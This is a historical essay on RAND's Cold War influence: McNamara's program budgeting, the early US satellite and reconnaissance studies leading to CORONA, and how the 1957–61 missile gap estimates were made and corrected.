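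The change let a secretary compare weapons across services. Suppose the Navy and the Air Force each want $1 billion, the Navy for missile submarines and the Air Force for ICBMs. Under the old system, the Navy would weigh the submarines against destroyers, the Air Force would weigh the ICBMs against fighters, and both might get their money. Under the new one, the secretary could ask which $1 billion would leave more warheads able to retaliate after a Soviet attack. If the submarines would leave 60 and the ICBMs 40, the Air Force had to explain why it should get the money. This was much the same test that Wohlstetter's team had applied to bases, and it helps explain why the services resented the Whiz Kids.

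In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told nearly all federal agencies to adopt the system. Most civilian agencies dropped it within a few years, but the Pentagon kept a version of it for decades.

McNamara would probably have taken control of the services' budgets even without RAND. He had made his name in financial management at the Ford Motor Company, and a 1958 law had strengthened the secretary's powers. But he lacked a way to compare one service's weapons with another's, and RAND's economists had one ready, along with people who could run it. The evidence for their influence is strong, because the same people published the ideas and then put them into practice within about two years. It is harder to say whether the system led to better decisions.

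### Did the strategists shape policy or justify it?

Some of the writers who credit the strategists with great influence also criticize them. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that RAND spread the belief that its way of thinking about the bomb was the only legitimate one. He also thought the strategists relied too much on calculation, with very little data. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018), an undergraduate history thesis, argues that the strategists fundamentally reshaped Pentagon policy-making. Its main example is Kaufmann, who worked for seven defense secretaries and wrote many of their speeches with considerable freedom.

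In *Blind Oracles* (2006), by contrast, the historian Bruce Kuklick argues that officials mostly acted for political and bureaucratic reasons, and that the experts' ideas mainly helped them justify what they had decided. Li's own evidence partly supports Kuklick. Kaufmann doubted that anyone could sensibly fight a nuclear war, and he wanted the United States to spend its money on conventional forces. Yet he spent years writing about nuclear strategy for his employers, so their needs must have determined at least some of what he wrote.

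Kuklick's argument fits the "no cities" doctrine well, because McNamara used the doctrine when it helped him with the allies and dropped it when the Air Force used it to ask for money. The argument fits program budgeting badly, since that system changed how the Pentagon made decisions as well as how it defended them. The bases study falls in between. The Air Force chose a remedy it already preferred, but it had first accepted RAND's warning that a surprise attack could destroy most of its bombers. An official who only wanted support for an existing plan would probably not have welcomed that warning.

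These are also among RAND's most famous cases, and they may not be typical. *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND* (Green, 2011), a review article first printed in the 1960s, describes how narrow case studies risk being trivial while broad ones tempt their authors into careless generalizations. RAND produced thousands of reports, and nobody seems to have checked a random sample to see how many changed a decision.

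The strategists' supporters also tend to credit RAND with ideas that began elsewhere. In 1945, before RAND existed, an Air Force board headed by General Carl Spaatz called for a bomber force on constant alert. Bernard Brodie was at Yale in 1946 when he wrote that the main purpose of the armed forces must now be to avert wars. In a 1954 essay, published before he joined RAND, Kaufmann argued that a threat is believable only if the enemy thinks the United States can carry it out, would do the enemy more harm than it stood to gain, and would really act. He thought a threat to answer small wars with nuclear weapons would fail this test because the United States had not used them in Korea. Brodie and Kaufmann would presumably have developed these ideas without RAND.

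Digby thinks RAND's advice carried weight largely because of its many detailed technical studies, on subjects from radio propagation to the hardening of bases. This is plausible, because an officer could dismiss a professor's general theory of deterrence more easily than a map showing that his own base would get less than an hour's warning. University scholars lacked the secret data and the engineers, so they could not easily have worked out how many bombers would survive an attack on a particular base.

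Other official advisers had such data. In December 1960 WSEG, the Pentagon's evaluation group, finished a study of the nuclear forces planned for 1964–67. Its summary went to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser (Chapla, 1961, *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31*). The group found that the president might get 15 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack and none of an attack from submarines. It concluded that a fairly small number of missiles, perhaps too few for the warning radars to detect, could destroy the few protected command posts. It recommended mobile command centers that could order retaliation if the fixed ones were lost.

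Wohlstetter and Rowen had called for much the same thing in 1959. The group may have drawn on their work, but it had its own staff and had done its own long study. So even without RAND, another strategy institute would probably have told the White House in 1961 that its command system was vulnerable.

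## RAND and the beginnings of US space policy

RAND's engineers described a workable satellite in 1946, eleven years before the Soviet Union launched the first one, Sputnik. At the time, nobody in Washington was sure what a satellite was for. The Air Force did not begin a satellite program until 1955, and spent little on it until Sputnik was in orbit. RAND's later advice on bomber bases, by contrast, concerned aircraft that the Air Force already owned and wanted to protect.

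### Three weeks in 1946

In October 1945 a group in the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, which had been studying captured German rocket papers, proposed a test satellite. The Navy could not afford one alone, so in March 1946 it asked the Army Air Forces to share the program. According to Perry's *Origins of the USAF Space Program 1945-1956*, an Air Force history, the Air Forces' staff saw satellites as an extension of strategic air power and did not want to look less competent than the Navy at a joint meeting in May. LeMay gave Project RAND three weeks to produce a study. Douglas assigned 50 scientists and engineers to it, and the study reached the Pentagon two days before the meeting.

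RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) was mainly an engineering study. RAND's engineers calculated that a vehicle moving at about 17,000 miles an hour above the atmosphere would circle the Earth every hour and a half. They wanted it to carry 500 pounds of scientific instruments. They first chose an altitude of 100 miles, but raised the altitude to about 300 miles after finding that even the thin air at 100 miles would soon drag the satellite down.

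Reaching that speed was the hard part. A rocket gains a speed of *c* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), where *c* is the speed of its exhaust, *m*₀ is its weight at ignition and *m*₁ is its weight when the fuel is gone. For alcohol and liquid oxygen, the fuels of the German V-2 missile, *c* is about 5,200 miles an hour. RAND's engineers thought that tanks, engines and other structure would make up about 16 percent of the total weight. Even with no payload, a single rocket would therefore reach only about 9,500 miles an hour.

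The engineers proposed stacking four rockets and dropping each one as it burned out. The rocket would weigh 2.5 times as much when each stage ignited as when that stage burned out, so each stage would add about 4,800 miles an hour. Four stages would add about 19,000, which left a margin for losses to gravity and air resistance. The whole rocket would weigh about 234,000 pounds. (Perry's figure of 302,055 counts the upper stages more than once.) A three-stage rocket burning hydrogen would have weighed only about 84,000 pounds, but the engineers discovered this too late to change the design.

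RAND estimated that the satellite project would take five years and cost $150 million. Perry considers this remarkably close to what the Navy's later Vanguard project needed, although Vanguard's satellite was much lighter. The Navy had first estimated $5 million to $8 million for a satellite four times as heavy as RAND's.

The report also listed uses for a satellite, such as observing the weather over enemy territory, seeing where bombs had landed, relaying radio messages and helping steer a missile to its target. At about 25,000 miles up, a satellite would keep pace with the Earth's rotation and stay within range of the same ground station, as many communications satellites now do from slightly lower.

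RAND's report suggests that a satellite could itself be brought down on a target and that later models might serve as long-range missiles, although Hall writes in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* that RAND's engineers ruled out the satellite as a weapons carrier. One of the report's contributors, the physicist Louis Ridenour, had published a short play that January in which thousands of bombs circle the Earth and an earthquake sets off a nuclear war. RAND set weapons aside more firmly in 1951, when it concluded that for many years satellites would carry too little to make weapons on them worthwhile.

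In February 1947 James Lipp, who headed RAND's missile division, added an argument about prestige. He thought the world would see the first nation to succeed in space as the leader in military and scientific technique. He asked readers to "imagine the consternation and admiration that would be felt here if" another country suddenly put up a satellite. Americans reacted to Sputnik much as he had predicted, though with more consternation than admiration. But Lipp did not predict that another country would be first. In the same passage, which Perry quotes more fully than RAND does, he wrote that the United States was probably better placed than any other nation to go into space.

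### No use worth the price

The May 1946 meeting ended without agreement, and the Navy and the Air Force kept arguing over who should have satellites. In March 1948 a group of civilian scientists reviewed both services' work for the Defense Department. They accepted that a satellite was feasible but found that neither service had shown a military or scientific use that justified the cost. They recommended postponing construction and leaving all further study to RAND. The government decided not to build a satellite, so RAND became the center of American satellite research.

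Budget cuts made the government unlikely to fund RAND's satellite. In December 1946 it cut that year's guided missile budget from $29 million to about $13 million, and within months it had cut the number of missile projects from 28 to 8. The satellite would have cost an average of $30 million a year, more than twice what remained for all the missiles.

Vannevar Bush, who chaired the board that controlled military research, ridiculed the idea of launching satellites "for some vaguely specified military purposes". He also dismissed long-range missiles and was badly wrong about them, but he was right that the military purposes of satellites were vague. In January 1948 the Air Force declared that satellites were logically its responsibility, then told RAND to advise it from time to time on what purpose a satellite could serve.

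Historians differ about the Air Force's attitude toward satellites. The editors of the NASA collection in which Hall's essay appears write that the Air Force virtually ignored the 1946 report, partly because its leaders would not support a study that questioned the manned bomber. Perry says that nearly everyone in the Air Force who looked closely at the idea became an enthusiast, and blames cautious scientific advisers, small budgets and rivalry between the services. The 1948 declaration suggests that Air Force leaders wanted the mission but would not give up anything else to pay for it. Salter, who was at RAND, gave a simpler explanation in *Engineering Techniques in Relation to Human Travel at Upper Altitudes* (1952), writing that satellites had lagged behind guided missiles because they had no strictly practical military use.

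Given what RAND had shown by 1948, postponement was reasonable. Lipp's point about prestige was the best argument for going first, but no military service had a budget for national prestige. The warning also took a long time to reach anyone who could act on it. According to the same NASA editors, top officials first received it directly in September 1953, in Aristid Grosse's *Report on the Present Status of the Satellite Problem*. President Harry Truman had asked Grosse, a physicist, to look into satellites, but Truman had left office by the time Grosse finished.

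### The politics of flying overhead

RAND also studied how other countries would react to a satellite. In 1949 it held a conference on the subject with Bernard Brodie and other academics, and in October 1950 Paul Kecskemeti, one of its social scientists, wrote *The Satellite Rocket Vehicle: Political and Psychological Problems*. An aircraft that enters another country's airspace without permission breaks international law, but no law defined how high that airspace extended. Kecskemeti expected Soviet leaders to see reconnaissance from orbit as a threat, because secrecy was one of their military advantages. He suggested that the United States might first launch an experimental satellite around the equator, where it would not cross Soviet territory. The 1946 report had also recommended an equatorial orbit, but because the satellite would pass over the same ground stations on every circuit.

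McDougall, in *The Heavens and the Earth*, treats RAND's 1950 report as the first of three basic documents of the American space program. The other two, both from 1958, are the law that created NASA and the National Security Council's space policy.

President Eisenhower adopted a similar plan in May 1955. A panel under James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had advised him to launch a small scientific satellite to establish "freedom of space", so that military satellites could follow. The administration then forbade the Air Force to launch its own satellite first. The Soviet Union ended up setting the precedent, as no government protested when Sputnik passed over its territory. Four days after the launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

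The evidence that RAND's study led to this policy is weak. Hall credits Killian's panel and Quarles, and reports that Killian considered RAND's proposed military satellite a "peripheral project". Some of RAND's thinking may have reached Killian's panel through Ridenour. He served on a 1952 Air Force reconnaissance panel which warned that flights over Soviet territory would need approval at the highest level, and most of its members later worked on Killian's panel. But Killian's group could easily have had the idea without RAND.

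### Project Feed Back and the weather

In 1950 the Defense Department gave the Air Force responsibility for military satellites, and the Air Force asked RAND for a detailed study. RAND reported in April 1951 that a television camera 350 miles up could show objects about 200 feet across, enough to find a major airfield. It judged that returning photographic film to Earth would be too difficult for early satellites.

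Project Feed Back, the larger study that followed, involved about 200 people, half of them from companies working under RAND. The design in its final report, published in March 1954, had to fit closely with the television equipment of the time. Each picture would cover a square 8 miles on a side. The smallest spot the camera could distinguish corresponded to about 40 feet on the ground. An object had to span about four such spots, or 150 to 200 feet, before an observer was likely to notice it, which is roughly the size of a bomber.

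The engineers also wanted each pass to cover a strip 400 miles wide, which took 50 pictures side by side. The satellite would move forward 8 miles in 1.7 seconds, so it had to take all 50 in that time, or about 30 pictures a second, the normal rate for commercial television. A rotating drum of mirrors would point the cameras at each square in turn. In a year the system would produce 30 million pictures, as many as the Air Force's photographic archive had gathered in a quarter of a century. Hall points out that RAND did not say where the Air Force would find people to look at them.

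This time the Air Force acted, and in March 1955 it issued a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite, known as WS-117L. In 1956 it chose the aircraft company Lockheed to build it. Robert Salter, a main author of the Feed Back report, had moved to Lockheed and helped design its winning bid. But the program received only a fraction of the money it needed, and in July 1957 the Defense Department restricted it to little more than studies.

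RAND's work on weather satellites was less original. The Space Review's *Dark clouds* describes how an Army officer, D. L. Crowson, argued in 1949 that pictures of clouds taken from V-2 rockets could help forecasters, even though a camera in orbit could not measure the wind, pressure and temperature that meteorologists relied on. Two years later Stanley Greenfield and William Kellogg of RAND tested the idea by using some of the same pictures to work out past weather over the American Southwest and comparing their answers with the records. The results were mixed, partly because nobody had studied how clouds relate to the weather below them, and only a satellite could supply enough pictures for such a study.

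NASA launched the first successful weather satellite, TIROS, in 1960. RAND probably contributed indirectly, because the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which built TIROS, had earlier developed Feed Back's television system for RAND. In 1959 Amrom Katz, a RAND physicist, urged the Air Force to build its own weather satellite and call it a "cloud reconnaissance satellite", a name he hoped would avoid a quarrel with NASA and the Weather Bureau. The Space Review remarks that Katz was rarely the first to have an idea but often the first to study it thoroughly, and much the same could be said of RAND's space work as a whole.

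### Bringing back the film

The best evidence for RAND's originality is its proposal to photograph the Soviet Union from space and return the film to Earth. The fullest account is in *Mert Davies* (Augenstein and Murray 2004), a tribute to the RAND mathematician Merton Davies. Augenstein and Murray had both worked closely with Davies, and RAND paid for the publication, so they had reason to be generous to both.

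In spring 1956 RAND formally recommended a satellite that would return its film to Earth. The Air Force objected vehemently, partly because the plan did not meet its existing requirements. RAND withdrew the recommendation, which dismayed many of its researchers. That June RAND argued in another study that film could survive the heat of re-entry, using calculations like those for missile warheads, but the Air Force paid the study little attention.

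Davies and Katz tried again in the summer of 1957 with a team of nine specialists and briefings designed to answer likely objections. The Air Force was now receptive. RAND published their full proposal on November 12, five weeks after Sputnik, and promised pictures with a resolution of about 60 feet by January 1959.

White House advisers had meanwhile reached a similar position for their own reasons. The U-2, a spy plane that had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956, would probably be safe from Soviet defenses for only a few years, and the advisers wanted a replacement quickly. In early 1958 the CIA and the Air Force began a secret film-return program called CORONA. To hide it, officials pretended to cancel the project. This fooled Davies and Katz, but by 1959 Katz had begun to suspect the truth. His remarks in classified papers made officials so nervous that they questioned him,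 told him about CORONA and had him stop mentioning it.

CORONA used the same first-stage rocket as RAND's proposal but otherwise differed considerably. RAND wanted a spinning camera and planned to drop the whole payload stage into the sea. CORONA kept its spacecraft steady and returned only the film, in a capsule that an aircraft caught as it parachuted down. The Air Force had developed that technique in 1956 to recover cameras from balloons it had sent across the Soviet Union in a program RAND had proposed.

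The CIA's 1973 history of CORONA does not mention the RAND proposal. Augenstein and Murray argue that the proposal proved film return could work, but concede that nobody can now tell whether it would have won national approval without the separate pressure from the White House. There is therefore good evidence that RAND influenced the Air Force, but little evidence that it influenced the CIA.

| Idea | Earliest source | RAND's part |
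|---|---|---|
| American satellite | Navy group, 1945, using German work | First comprehensive study of military uses, with a realistic cost |
| Satellite to test reactions to overflight | Apparently RAND, 1950 | Influence on later policy unproven |
| Forecasting from cloud pictures | Crowson, 1949 | Tested the idea and promoted it |
| Television reconnaissance | Navy and RAND studies of the 1940s | Detailed design that led to WS-117L |
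| Returning film from orbit | Apparently RAND, though others made comparable studies | Persuaded the Air Force on a later attempt |
| Detecting missile launches by their heat | Lockheed | None |

RAND's better preparation helped change the Air Force's mind between 1956 and 1957, as its briefings were well received even before Sputnik. But large sums for satellites arrived only after Sputnik, when officials had an urgent need and the missile program had produced rockets powerful enough to reach orbit. RAND's earlier studies then saved time because much of the engineering was already on paper. A House committee also asked RAND for a plain account of space flight, which became *Astronautics and Its Applications*, and explained that it had chosen RAND for its integrity and independence. In this case, early technical foresight was useful once a sponsor had a need and a budget, but eleven years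 of it had not created either.

In August 1960 an Air Force plane caught a CORONA capsule whose film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Wohlstetter's team had had to guess at Soviet forces, but intelligence analysts could now search most of the country for airfields and launch sites. Within about a year the photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had very few ICBMs. But for some time secrecy rules kept the pictures from RAND's researchers, including Davies.

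## How the missile gap estimate was made and why it was wrong

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials, politicians and journalists believed in a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in ICBMs that either existed already or soon would. In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1961, but it turned out to have only four launchers. The agencies produced the missile estimates, while RAND had explained what a force of that size could do to American bombers. The most detailed account of the estimates is Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history from the early 1970s that has since been declassified.

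### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

The missile gap followed a similar mistake about bombers. At the Aviation Day air show over Moscow in July 1955, American air attachés counted 28 Bison heavy bombers, a new Soviet model. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed. In 1956 the official estimate predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, analysts later blamed the mistake on a Soviet deception at the show. Some suspected that the same planes had flown past twice, though nobody has confirmed it.

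Fred Kaplan describes the other inputs in a chapter of *The Wizards of Armageddon* reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. Air Force analysts estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory that built the Bison, partly from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that a second factory would follow. They had also calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to destroy its presumed American targets, so the resulting production estimate seemed to confirm what they already believed.

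CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the flaw by reading the numbers on the planes' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed batches of ten. By early 1960 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 heavy bombers in total.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik. That November, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. Kaplan argues that Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number. His account probably oversimplifies a little, but there was no evidence of 500 missiles at the time. By August 1958, the CIA had counted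 only six Soviet ICBM tests.

### What the test launches seemed to show

Test launches were the best evidence because American radar and other sensors could detect them from outside the Soviet Union. The first serious quarrel was over whether the CIA was detecting them all. In August 1958 Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Secretary of the Air Force, brought Thomas Lanphier to meet CIA director Allen Dulles. Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Dulles that the agency was missing many tests.

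Lanphier's company had found that a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Six Soviet tests were too few to fit a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier saw this contradiction but concluded that the test count was too low. An interagency committee found no sign of extra tests and suspected that his sources had counted shorter-range missiles. Over the next several months, Dulles and his staff slowly accepted that the error was in the forecast.

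A year later, Dulles asked a panel of senior people from the American missile programs, led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, to examine the evidence. When an earlier version of the panel met in November 1958, the Soviet Union had carried out 10 ICBM tests, and the members expected 20 to 30 more by July 1959. When they met again that August, there had been only 15 more.

The panel reasoned that a country in a hurry would test faster, so the Soviet program must be "deliberate" and not a crash effort. It expected only about 10 missiles in the short term, but still thought the Soviet Union might have 400 to 500 operational by late 1962. Because of the slow testing, the panel dropped only the crash version of the 1957 forecast and left the original total almost unchanged.

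The panel was much better at judging the missile's engineering than at predicting what the Soviet government would do. It correctly estimated that the missile, called the SS-6 by American analysts, weighed about 500,000 pounds and could carry a 6,000-pound warhead. But the members also had no doubt that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely, because tests continued and they saw no sign of a replacement. They had even discussed whether some of the launches were for the space program, which kept using the SS-6 as its main rocket.

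The SS-6 was an awkward weapon because its very cold liquid propellant could not stay in the missile for long and each site needed an enormous amount of equipment. Soviet leaders decided to build very few and wait for the smaller SS-7, whose propellant could stay in its tanks. Parkinson and Potter consider the American analysts' ignorance of this decision the major flaw in the estimate that followed.

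### One factory or two

On February 9, 1960, the agencies approved their most important estimate, which has a 1959 number, NIE 11-8-59. In the text, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960), they assumed "for planning purposes" that the Soviet Union had about 10 operational missiles on January 1, 1960. They admitted that they had no direct evidence of how the Soviets meant to deploy them.

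They then tried to work out how many missiles Soviet planners would want. They had no Soviet plans to read, so they calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy SAC's air bases and the unprotected missile sites and command posts. For mid-1961, they calculated 225 if the missile was the best the evidence allowed, and 470 if it was the worst. Including the protected missile sites and naval bases raised these figures to 480 and 1,340.

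The agencies thought that Soviet leaders would not try to build 480 missiles, because that would take a crash program and there was no sign of one. They predicted a smaller force that could still deter the United States and strike American forces that seemed about to attack. They based this judgment about Soviet intentions on a list of American targets.

The agencies calculated their numbers by assuming that one large assembly plant was already working and would build up to 15 missiles a month, and that construction crews would finish up to nine launchers a month. On these assumptions, the plant would have made 230 missiles by mid-1961, with 175 in the operational force and 140 on launchers. If a second plant began deliveries six to nine months after the first, the totals would be 350 missiles made and 200 on launchers.

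The two ends of the 140 to 200 range are the results for one factory and for two, rather than a margin of error. The range left out the possibility that the factory would make only a few missiles, which is what happened. The agencies also made no allowance for breakdowns or bottlenecks, although they wrote that such delays were usual.

The table compares the estimate's forecasts with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis found. The last two columns show each forecast divided by that number.

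| Date | Joint estimate | Air Force dissent | Actual launchers | Joint estimate ÷ actual | Air Force ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 | 35–50 | 46 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 | 7–9 | 10 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 | 4–5 | 7 |

The ratios are highest for mid-1961 because the actual number was so small. They then fall, mainly because the Soviet Union began to deploy its newer missiles. But the joint estimate's error grew in absolute terms. It was 136 to 196 missiles too high for mid-1961 and 259 to 359 too high for mid-1963.

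For mid-1961, the Air Force's figure is within the joint range. The State Department and the Joint Staff also favored the high end of that range, while the Army and Navy favored the low end. The Air Force disagreed more about what the missiles were for than about how many there would be in 1961. Its intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, believed that Soviet leaders wanted "decisive military superiority" and would keep building until they had it. That belief explains why his figures rise so much faster after 1961.

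### What the Soviet Union could build and what it probably would

A capability estimate is the most a rival could build, which may be far more than it is likely to build. Suppose a rival's shipyard could launch 12 submarines a year. Analysts think there is a one-in-four chance that it will build all 12, an even chance that it will build four, and a one-in-four chance that it will build none. The capability estimate is 12, but the average weighted by those chances is five. Both numbers are useful to a navy, as long as it doesn't treat the capability estimate as a forecast.

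Until 1960, officials mostly gave Congress estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build and compared them with the number the United States planned to build. This made the gap look enormous. In late 1957 the estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1961, while the United States had scheduled 65 Atlas missiles for that year. In 1959 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

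His successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress in January 1960 that there was no missile gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, Gates explained that earlier figures had shown "theoretical Soviet capability" and the new ones showed what the Soviet Union would probably do. The change was sensible, but it looked suspicious in an election year. Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who hoped to run for president, opened a hearing on January 29 by asking why the administration had changed the basis for its estimates. Dulles answered that the agencies also had more evidence than before, and then faced hours of hostile questions.

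The senators had some reason for doubt, because the new figures still depended heavily on what the Soviets could build. The agencies had lowered their estimate of Soviet ambitions, but they then calculated how many missiles one or two factories could produce if everything went well. An estimate of what was likely should have given some weight to the possibility that the Soviets would wait for a better missile. Calling the result "probable" made it sound more certain than the evidence allowed.

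### The search for launch sites

After the hearing, Dulles ordered the agencies to reexamine the evidence, and the CIA set up a task force of about 30 analysts under Proctor. A separate interagency group checked about 95 places that might hold ICBMs. Many came from a list the Air Force had not shared until the group formally asked for it. The group confirmed only one site, the test range at Tyuratam. It judged four others possible, could not decide about twelve, and doubted or rejected the rest.

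Proctor and his deputy, Roland Inlow, also asked American contractors what it took to deploy a missile force. From their answers, Inlow estimated that 500 missiles would require up to half a million construction workers and many factories. An effort on that scale should have left traces. The Air Force replied that the traces existed and American intelligence had missed them. According to Kaplan, SAC's intelligence officers gave briefings on missiles that the Russians had supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries.

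A search that finds nothing should lower the estimated chance that a large missile program exists, though only slightly if the search covered little ground. Suppose analysts put that chance at 80 percent and think a search would have a 60 percent chance of finding a sign of such a program if it existed. After one search finds nothing, their estimate should fall to about 62 percent. After a second, independent search finds nothing, it should fall to 39 percent. The Air Force treated each failure as a sign of better hiding, so no failed search could have lowered its estimate.

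At the time, American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down a plane sent to photograph two suspected ICBM sites, Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over Soviet territory then stopped. Photographs of the launch facilities at those sites might have ended the argument a year earlier.

### The corrections of 1960 and 1961

Later accounts disagree about when the estimates fell and who was right first. Kaplan puts the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 missiles for mid-1961 in the February 1960 estimate. In that estimate's declassified text, the two services say only that the number would be toward the low side of 140 to 200. Their much lower forecast appears in the next estimate, dated August 1, 1960, which had 36 dissenting footnotes. The August figures in the table come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*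 (1961), a memorandum written for a senior CIA official in May 1961.

| Date of estimate | CIA or joint figure for mid-1961 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9, 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | Near 140 |
| August 1, 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 7, 1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | "A few" |
| September 21, 1961 | 10–25, as the current strength | Dissented, expecting faster deployment | Accepted the joint figure |

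Analysts received several kinds of evidence between August 1960 and September 1961. In October 1960 an SS-7 exploded at Tyuratam and killed many people, including the head of the Soviet missile forces. Analysts gradually worked out what had happened and realized that a newer ICBM was on its way. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told them that Khrushchev was bluffing and hardly had an ICBM program. Meanwhile, the new reconnaissance satellites were photographing much of the Soviet Union.

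In February 1961 McNamara, newly in office, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, but the official estimate had not changed. The CIA (1961) issued the first large reduction in the estimate on June 7. Even then, the agencies could not decide whether they had found so few sites because few existed or because they had not looked everywhere.

In early September, Hyland's panel met again with mostly new members, including Arthur Raymond, a RAND vice president. It concluded that the Soviet Union had no more than 25 working launch pads, too few for a first strike. Two weeks later the agencies agreed. Their estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, State Department copy, Office of the Historian), reports a "sharp downward revision" for ICBMs but stands by the agencies' figures for medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe.

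### What RAND contributed

RAND had begun to worry about Soviet ICBMs three years before the first one flew. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, examined what such missiles could do to SAC's bombers. They used a standard formula for the chance that one missile destroys one target:

1 − (1/2)^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the aiming point in which half the missiles land. For a 500-kiloton warhead and a bomber in the open, the lethal radius was about 17,400 feet. With an assumed CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet, each missile that arrives has a little under a one-half chance of destroying the bomber, and three will destroy about 85 percent of the bombers near the aiming point. A strong underground shelter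 would reduce the lethal radius to about 3,600 feet and the chance per missile to less than 3 percent.

They concluded that about 150 missiles could destroy more than 80 percent of SAC's bombers if the bombers had no shelters and no warning. They checked that the Soviet Union could afford that many missiles and would have enough nuclear material for them, but did not predict that it would build them. For the nuclear material, they relied on an Air Force estimate. They wrote that shelters would cost much less than leaving the bombers exposed, "provided the threat is a real one".

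They were less careful about Soviet intentions. They assumed that Soviet leaders, unless desperate or bungling, would attack if and only if they were confident of destroying most of SAC. But Soviet leaders might easily have been confident of that and still not wanted a nuclear war. The assumption made any Soviet force large enough to destroy most of SAC a reason to expect an attack, so the number of missiles mattered a great deal.

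In its 1956 follow-up to the bomber bases study, RAND examined a hypothetical attack by 250 ICBMs in 1961. It assumed that fewer than half the missiles would work, and that each missile that reached a base would have about a 40 percent chance of damaging the aircraft there. Under these assumptions, the attack would have damaged about 70 percent of SAC's bombers and tankers, even with a third of the force ready to take off within 15 minutes.

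A rough version of this calculation shows how much the conclusion depended on the missile count. It assumes that half the missiles arrive, that the attacker spreads them evenly over the 55 bases SAC then planned to have, and that no bomber takes off in time.

| Soviet ICBMs | Where the number comes from | Share of bombers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | RAND's 1956 study | 68% |
| 200 | High end of the February 1960 estimate for mid-1961 | 60% |
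| 140 | Low end of the same estimate | 47% |
| 50 | Army and Navy, August 1960 | 18% |
| 4 | Actual launchers in mid-1961 | Less than 2% |

RAND thought it was being cautious. It assumed Soviet strength at or below Air Force intelligence figures, and noted that earlier intelligence had often underestimated Soviet progress. But the Air Force figures were so inflated that even lower assumptions could still be far too high. Another attack in the 1956 study used 300 Bears, a long-range Soviet bomber, but by 1960 the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had stopped building them after about 60.

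RAND also had little chance to discover the problem. Kaplan writes that after 1958 the CIA stopped giving the joint estimates to RAND and other outside contractors. RAND's analysts then saw mainly the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies disagreed. A study that assumed 150 or 250 missiles seemed more than reasonable to people who had read that 500 were coming.

The 1956 study called comparisons of American and Soviet missile numbers irrelevant to deterrence, and warned that people might use exaggerated estimates to argue for copying the enemy. RAND's test was how much of SAC would survive an attack. By that test, there could be a dangerous gap even if the United States had more missiles.

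### The Gaither Report

RAND's argument reached the White House in 1957 through the Gaither Committee. The chairman, the lawyer Rowan Gaither, also headed RAND's board, and Wohlstetter briefed the committee. Eisenhower had wanted a second opinion on how to warn of an attack and protect civilians, but the members widened the subject to include the survival of the bombers. Their report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, warned that SAC might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs by 1959 and called for faster reaction times, more dispersal, many more American missiles and a very expensive program of fallout shelters.

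The committee finished on November 7, 1957, a month after Sputnik, and newspapers soon described its secret conclusions. The estimate of 500 Soviet missiles is dated November 12, so the members cannot have relied on the finished version, though they may have heard similar figures in briefings. RAND fairly clearly influenced the committee's view of SAC, but there is no sign that RAND supplied anyone's count of Soviet missiles.

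Eisenhower was less alarmed than the committee. In 1958 he had an aide find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the aide's findings made him doubt the missile gap too. He also knew about the spy flights, which he could not mention in public. His critics knew about neither the flights nor the disagreements among the agencies, so they saw his calm as complacency.

### Why the estimates were so high

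Most of the error came from missing evidence and a wrong assumption about the SS-6. Soviet boasting, party politics and the interests of the armed services made the error larger or harder to correct.

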